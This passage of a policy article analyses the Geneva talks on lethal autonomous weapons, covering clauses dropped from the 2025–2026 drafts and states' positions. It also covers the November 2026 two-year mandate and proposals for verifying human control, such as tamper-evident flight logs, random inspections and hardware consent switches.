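
| Subject | December 2025 draft | By the end of the September session |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Needed to comply with international law, especially the law of war | Kept, but tied to the law that applies in armed conflict |
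| Legal assessment and ethics | A person assesses the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations" | The reference to ethics is gone |
| "Predictable", "reliable", "traceable", "explainable" | Absent, but restored in the July draft | Deleted again |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages as well as in use | References to both deleted |
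| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | Deleted by the chair on September 3 |
| Weapons that change their own mission | No significant change without a person's intervention | Absent, according to France |
| Weapons modified after approval | A new review if the change is significant | Absent, according to France |
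| Type of target | Military objects only | Removed before the July draft |

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed the clause on making and transferring weapons. He explained that some states would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the clause's removal.

The December draft had already dropped the words "predictable" and "reliable" once. It left out an earlier draft's request that states ensure a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for its use. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked for this language to be restored.

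"Predictable" and "reliable" mean different things. If testers discover that a drone mistakes every crane truck for a rocket launcher, the error becomes predictable, but the drone still isn't reliable. A drone that picks the right target 99 times in 100 is fairly reliable, even if nobody can explain or predict its failures. Australia warned that such terms have separate technical meanings, which is a fair reason to define them, as In den Bosch had tried to do on September 3. By his account, the final report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. That requirement serves part of the purpose of "predictable", but it doesn't cover how often the weapon is right.

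The Post also reported the deletion of a requirement that people check certain AI-identified military targets before a strike. The December draft did not require a person to check each target. Its closest clause required a person to assess legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. If the Post's sources meant a later version of that clause, the session removed a requirement for a person to make a legal judgement about the weapon's use, which they could have made before launch. A general duty to approve every target would fit badly in a text that permits some weapons to select targets without human intervention.

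The Post pointed out that the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons contains provisions similar to the deleted ones. This suggests the American delegation objected less to the ideas than to putting them in a text that might become a treaty. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch argued that the United States prefers voluntary guidance when it wants to keep a military advantage.

### New rules or existing law

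The ICRC and many states, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico, Panama and Switzerland, want a binding two-tier treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Switzerland would also accept a mixture of binding and political commitments. The ICRC still wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which it recommended in 2021. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire these weapons.

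The ICRC repeated its recommendation to use the permitted weapons only against objects that are military by nature. Other objects may be military targets only temporarily. A civilian bus that has carried soldiers, for example, may be back in ordinary service by the time the weapon arrives.

The strongest case for new rules is that existing law imposes duties on people without specifying what they must know or do when a machine picks the target. Austria argued that without new rules, states risk developing a "myriad of national approaches". Britain and the United States already let their own officials decide how much human involvement is "appropriate".

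Russia replies that the law of war already applies in full to weapons with AI. It says human control is important, but each state should decide what form it takes. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm. One argument in an official record of the 2023 debate is that these weapons can perform better than human operators "by reducing the likelihood of error" (United Nations, 2023). If that is right, banning them could lead to more civilian deaths.

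The United States also opposes a binding treaty, but in September it presented its objections as largely technical. It wanted the text to state existing law accurately and to separate legal duties from good practice. States belong to different treaties, so a sentence that repeats existing law for one state may create a new duty for another. Turkey, for example, has not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on attacks, and it insisted that "human judgment" and "control" create no new legal standard. India warned against stigmatising a technology or impeding legitimate research.

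These states are right that a treaty should not require more care in using an accurate drone than in using inaccurate artillery without a good reason. Czechia also wanted to avoid rules that would automatically cover missile defences, which have only seconds to react. But the argument that autonomous weapons make fewer errors depends on evidence, and governments that believe they do should be willing to accept the word "reliable".

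### The two-year mandate of November 2026

By September, 76 states supported starting negotiations. Human Rights Watch reported that 70 of them were parties to the Convention, which is a majority of its parties, but the Convention makes decisions by consensus. Before the Convention's review conference opened on November 16, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

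*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reported that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings that week. Delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday, November 21. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

The new mandate is to produce an instrument, rather than only the "elements of an instrument" required before. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. Any of the 128 parties can still block the result in 2028.

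Governments that want to move faster could negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, producing bans that the United States, Russia and China have not joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a clear standard and put pressure on states that did not join, but it would not bind the states with the largest programmes. South Africa wants binding negotiations but warned in September that moving the talks could deepen divisions. Panama doubted that it was worth keeping an expert group that would only repeat the discussions of the past ten years.

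### Could anyone verify human control?

Inspectors would have trouble verifying a protocol that required a person to choose every target. If they found drones in a depot that could search for tanks by themselves, the army could say its pilots always make the choice, and the drones would look the same whether or not that was true. An army could also install harmless software before an inspection and restore the search mode the next day. Chemical weapons are easier to verify because inspectors can take samples, and a stock of nerve gas is hard to hide or replace.

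The Geneva texts don't solve this problem. The December draft left legal reviews and investigations to each state and made sharing information about the reviews voluntary. Turkey put on record that nothing in the final report requires states to share source code or training data. The United States has proposed voluntary exchanges on how states apply the law, which could build confidence among participating states but would be unlikely to expose a state that cheats.

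A log of each flight that records the human approval and when the radio link failed would be better evidence. The army's computers could calculate a digital fingerprint of each day's entries and deposit it with a neutral body, to prevent the army from rewriting the log after a bad strike. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the operation, but any later change to the entries would produce a different one. Investigators could then ask for the log of one strike and check that it was genuine.

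Logs would work fairly well for terminal guidance, because the pilot chooses the target while the link still works. The control station would keep the record even if the drone exploded. But an army could leave a secret flight out of the log, and an entry doesn't prove that the pilot looked carefully.

Random inspections could make large-scale cheating risky. If an army put forbidden software on 1% of its 10,000 drones, inspectors who examined 100 at random would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one that carried it. If 5% carried the software, the chance would be over 99%. These figures assume that the army shows the inspectors every drone and has no time to change the software first. Armies would also resist such inspections, because an enemy who learned how the software recognises a tank could build better decoys.

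A treaty could require a hardware consent switch that arms the warhead only after it receives a code from the operator. This would make inspection easier, because the switch is hard to remove without a trace. An army could still load the codes before launch, so inspectors would also have to check how it issues them. For a drone that uses terminal guidance, the operator could send the code when choosing the target, before jamming cuts the link.

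Limits on use are easier to check from outside. The December draft called for restrictions on the types of target, area, duration and number of attacks a weapon could make on its own. Investigators can often use wreckage, satellite images and witnesses to establish where a drone struck and what it hit. If the treaty banned autonomous attacks in towns, a drone found in the ruins of a town market would be evidence of a breach. But the army could reply that a pilot had flown the drone by hand, in which case the ban would not apply.

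The September definition suggests an answer to that defence. In den Bosch said that what matters is "what a system is capable of doing", although a weapon still falls outside the definition if people chose the specific target. A protocol could therefore treat every drone that can search for targets as autonomous unless its user produces a record showing that people chose the target. Investigators would no longer have to prove which mode the drone had used, and a missing record would count against the army that should have kept it.

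Some honest armies would lose records in battle, so a missing log should lead to an investigation, not an automatic finding of guilt. Adopting the rule under the Convention would also require Russia's consent, and Russia wants each state to choose its own methods of control.
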